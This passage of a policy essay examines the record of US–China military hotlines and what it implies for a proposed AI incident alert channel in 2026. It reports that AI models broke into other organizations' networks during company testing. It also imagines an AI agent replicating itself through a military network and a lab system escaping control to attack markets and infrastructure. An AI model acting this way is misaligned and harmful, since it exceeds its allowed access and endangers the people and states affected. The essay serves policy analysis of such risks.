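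By the summer of 2026 American officials were describing the relationship as repaired. Alvaro Smith, the deputy assistant secretary for China, said in July that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026) in Stars and Stripes. Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the PLA's anniversary, where a guest would be expected to sound positive. He also credited Hegseth with fixing a "once broken" channel, although the channels China cut in 2022 had all reopened before Hegseth took office.

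Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, told Robson that Trump's trade war had helped. He argued that Washington could offer better military relations without looking weak because it had shown it would accept economic losses. That might explain why contacts increased in 2026, but not why they restarted in 2023, when there was no comparable trade war. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, was more guarded than Smith at the same event. He welcomed the improvement but listed four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, beginning with Taiwan.

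The routine safety meetings continued through the autumn. Officers held the annual MMCA meeting and the year's second MMCA working group in Shanghai on November 18–20, 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and settled the agenda for the 2027 working group. Agendas had caused trouble before, possibly including the failed meeting of December 2020, so agreeing on one early removes a likely source of dispute.

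Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the same three days. Both said they wanted relations to stay stable, though they remained divided over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The safety talks therefore took place when both presidents wanted good relations, which is when Chinese officers have usually been willing to talk.

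### The promised memorandum

The main new proposal of 2026 is a memorandum on crisis communication. After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two militaries had promised to sign it "as soon as possible". According to a yam News commentary, the promise appeared in China's list of results from the visit but not in the American one. yam News still expected the two sides to sign soon, because the US military had long wanted better procedures for the two militaries to notify each other.

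The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, the obvious place to take the idea further, met in Washington on November 2–3. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official ranking just below Smith, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, led the Chinese side. According to the American account, reproduced in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly. The account does not mention a memorandum.

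China's account does not mention one either. Chen Xi, a Defense Ministry spokesperson, said on November 13 that the group had discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, according to the Global Times (2026). Chen also said this was the group's fourth meeting. The Pentagon describes the meetings as annual, but the first was in October 2020, so the group has met only four times in six years.

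Chen had been asked about reports that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China, and confirmed neither trip. The reports came from Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York nonprofit. Paparo's visit would be the first by a US Pacific commander since 2015, according to Sputnik's *媒体：美防长与印太司令或很快访华* (2026). The two governments could sign the memorandum during such a visit, although neither has said that it is planning one.

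In mid-November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that disagreement inside the US administration was slowing the negotiations. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profile, summarizes that report and adds that the two sides hoped to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the memorandum's reported absence from the American list in September.

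If the report is accurate, the United States is now delaying a new arrangement that China is publicly promising, which partly reverses their earlier roles. Washington proposed the DTL in 2004 and waited more than three years for Beijing to show interest. The disagreement among American officials may be between those who oppose any new agreement with the PLA and those who want firmer commitments than China has offered. Experience with the earlier agreements would give the second group good reason to hold out.

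Neither government appears to have announced a signing by December 5, 2026, so the memorandum is probably still unsigned. Neither has published a draft. The most detailed public procedure for an urgent call is still the voluntary annex to the 2014 memorandum, which lets the other side decline.

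## The AI incident channel and what the military record implies for it

The Woodside summit of November 2023 restored the military talks and started a separate track on AI, which the White House said was meant to address the risks of advanced systems. Officials first met for the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. A few weeks later, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned that the diplomats would have to agree on practical measures quickly for the talks to be more than a "talk shop".

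In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They attached no communication line or procedure to this principle, and it did not stop either country from using AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of doing so, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

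### From a trade meeting to a summit

The proposal for an AI incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, although Beijing had long wanted to renegotiate them. China did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

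The proposal followed several disclosures by AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both revealed that their models broke into other organizations' networks during internal testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Within a week of the Manhattan meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue on AI.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical texts side by side. The American text says the countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says they agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), although the White House said both leaders had agreed to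 use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The different terms probably reflect Trump's dislike of the word AI more than a disagreement about substance. They could still cause trouble if officials have to decide whether a fairly ordinary program counts as "super intelligence". Each text has only one sentence about the channel, but both governments announced it, whereas the promised military memorandum reportedly appeared only in China's list of results.

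### What the two governments have left unsaid

Bessent gave a fuller description on November 10, saying he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue or said who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one.

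Neither government appears to have answered those questions by December 5, or to have announced that the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and officials might count that as the promised exchange, but a meeting of presidents is poorly suited to settling details such as who staffs the channel overnight. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

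The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI, which the public knows mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Either version goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

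In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, US technicians find an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) copying itself from machine to machine inside a military logistics network. They trace its traffic to servers rented by a Chinese AI company, but cannot tell whether the company lost control of it during a test, a criminal stole it, or the PLA sent it.

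The table compares two ways of contacting China. The first follows the DTL's voluntary timetable, under which the other side should reply within 24 hours and both sides should try to complete the call within 48. The second is a desk staffed around the clock that must acknowledge every alert within 30 minutes and report back within four hours, two deadlines that are also invented.

| Time after discovery | DTL-style request | Staffed desk |
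|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Pentagon proposes a call, in writing | The US desk sends an alert with the server addresses and the times of the intrusion |
| 2½ hours | No reply due | The Chinese desk confirms receipt |
| 6 hours | No reply due | The Chinese desk reports that it has reached the company, or that it is still looking |
| 26 hours | The PLA's yes or no is due | Further reports have followed as the facts came in |
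| 50 hours | Two senior officers speak, if the PLA said yes | Senior officials may be talking too, with the facts in front of them |

Two willing governments could talk within the hour, sooner than the DTL timetable provides. But a call can also take longer than the timetable, as Milley's did on October 30, 2020, when he reassured the PLA four days after the Joint Staff sent the request to Beijing. While waiting for a call, American commanders would have to decide whether to shut down part of their own network, attack the servers in China, or treat the intrusion as the first move in a war.

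The desk would get the server addresses to someone who could have the agent switched off. It would also make silence easier to interpret. It is not unusual for a DTL request to go unanswered for ten hours, but if the desk failed to acknowledge a message within 30 minutes, the Americans would know that something was wrong.

The desk could not settle who sent the agent. A duty officer in Beijing would have no authority to say that the PLA was not involved. If Freeman and McFarland are right about how the Chinese system works, a statement on the PLA's involvement might take days through any channel. The Americans might not believe it anyway. In 2023, US officials rejected China's claim that its balloon was a civilian craft, and they could likewise reject a true statement that the agent belonged to a private company.

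If the countries were reversed, the US desk would have to tell China that an American model was inside a PLA network, perhaps before the company's lawyers had finished their review. The military channels offer little evidence on whether Washington would do that promptly, because in most of the well-known incidents the Americans were the ones who wanted to talk.

### Testing the design proposals

Each of the main proposals for the channel responds to something that went wrong with the military ones.

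**Civilian ownership.** A civilian office could run the channel, so that the PLA would not control whether anyone answered. The likely candidate in Beijing is the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which already handles AI. Washington has no equivalent and divides the subject among several bodies, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne. The balloon dispute supports the idea of a civilian channel, because Chinese diplomats kept talking to American officials while China's defense minister refused a call. However, five of the eight measures that China announced in August 2022 targeted civilian cooperation, so civilian ownership would not protect the channel once Chinese leaders decided to punish Washington.

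The channel's origin in trade talks adds the risk that China could withhold alerts in response to chip controls, as it has withheld military talks over Taiwan. It is mildly encouraging that Xi, by Bessent's account, agreed to the understanding on military AI even though the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

**Routine use.** *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Ruhl makes a similar case for a shared culture of using hotlines. Regular contact would reveal practical faults, such as a wrong address or a form that nobody can translate, and teach each side what the other's normal messages look like. But the DTL's history of answered test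 calls and unanswered urgent ones suggests that the habit of answering routine calls does not carry over to emergencies. Drills would be more useful if they included awkward cases, such as an alert about a break-in at a government agency.

The usual model for written alerts is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how the American and Russian centers exchange short, formatted messages around the clock, so nobody has to find a general who is free and willing to talk. A clerk can confirm receipt without taking a position, so this proposal comes closest of all to addressing the failure that American officials describe most often, in which a call goes unanswered because no junior officer dares to speak.

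But the nuclear centers carry notices that arms control agreements require, and the United States and China have no agreement requiring notices about AI. Without one, the desk might have nothing to send, even if it worked perfectly. Ruhl proposes a short accord modeled on the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement, which dealt with reporting nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline.

Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarizes, notes that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for an alert. Bessent's original phrase, "a national security event," leaves each government to judge its own case, much as the Pentagon uses classified criteria to decide which intercepts count as risky. A factual test, such as whether an agent has entered a foreign government's network without permission, would leave less room for judgment. A clear threshold would make it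 easier to prove afterwards that a government had failed to send an alert, but it would not make a government report an incident it preferred to hide. If officials set the threshold too low, serious alerts would get lost among trivial ones.

**Parallel lines.** Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which could operate alongside a civilian desk. Ruhl suggests that an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing hotlines might be enough. Extra lines help when one office is unwilling or confused, as when the PLA skipped the MMCA meeting in December 2020 but still sought a call with Milley. They help much less when top leaders decide to refuse contact, as in August 2022. They can also carry conflicting messages. In the hypothetical case, the Foreign Ministry might send a reassuring note while the PLA said nothing.

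**A written promise not to suspend contact** might have made China's public cancellation of meetings more embarrassing. It would not have helped with the DTL, which China never formally suspended. A promise to acknowledge every alert would be more useful, because each breach would be visible the same day. Officials would also need a forum for reviewing failures. The yearly review of DTL calls depends on the DPCT, which China cancelled in 2022.

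### How AI incidents differ from incidents at sea

One reason for optimism is that an AI incident could threaten both countries at once. Ruhl imagines a third country's laboratory losing control of a system that then buys up assets on the world's stock markets and tries to break into critical infrastructure. China would have good reason to answer a call in that case. The theory that Beijing distrusts hotlines because they make American patrols safer would not apply, because the incident would not involve patrols.

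The events of 2022 weaken this argument, because China suspended climate talks even though climate change also threatens both countries. Many AI incidents would also harm only one side, at least at first, as in the invented case. And Chinese officials might come to think that an AI channel lets American companies take risks and call Beijing when something goes wrong, which is similar to how they are said to see the military channels. No Chinese official seems to have said this publicly about AI.

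A second difference is that a private company may be the first to know about an AI incident, and for some time the only one, whereas a navy knows within minutes that one of its planes has hit another. Al-Sayed notes that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. US rules only encourage companies to share their models with the government. A 30-minute deadline between two governments is of little use if the company takes eight weeks to tell either of them. Al-Sayed concludes that the nuclear model is pointless without state regulation of AI companies. That seems right for incidents that begin inside a laboratory, but when the victim of an intrusion discovers it first, the channel could work without any new law.

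An alert may also reveal to a rival that a company's safeguards failed, or that a certain network is easy to enter. The receiver may suspect that the "accident" is a cover story for spying. Bessent's remark in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks suggests that American officials might read a Chinese alert that way. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposes starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. In the invented case, a list of server addresses might be enough to stop the agent without either side explaining how it got in.

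Some incidents may move too fast for a crisis channel to help, since even a well-run desk takes minutes to respond. Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Limits set in advance would matter more in such cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, for example, has proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed her proposal.

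A system of alerts would also miss some incidents entirely. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN investigation that Biddle describes. Nobody could have sent an alert, because the people acting on the report did not know it was wrong. They could have asked China about the ship, though they would have had little reason to trust the answer. A channel for AI incidents should therefore carry questions as well as warnings.

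### Whether a channel gives false comfort

Skeptics of an AI channel point to the military record. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that Washington and Beijing have negotiated several agreements on crisis communication, but that Beijing rarely uses the links in a crisis. Leaders who expect Beijing to answer may prepare less for the possibility that it won't. The essay still defends the effort to establish these links, noting that in 1950 Washington did not ask Beijing whether its indirect warnings about entering the Korean War were serious.

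Lonergan (2026) sets a lower standard in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The dialogue and channel would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, which could make accidental escalation less likely but could not prevent deliberate escalation. By that standard, Milley's 2020 call counts as a modest success for the DTL, and China's refusals do not show that the line was worthless.

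The military record offers little direct evidence that crisis channels created false comfort. American commanders complained about unanswered calls for years, so they were hardly relying on the channels, and the Pentagon attributed the dangerous intercepts to a deliberate Chinese campaign. With AI, false comfort is more of a danger in domestic policy. The Straits Times reported that Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails. If the channel becomes a reason to delay rules for AI companies, the government may learn of an incident too late to use it.
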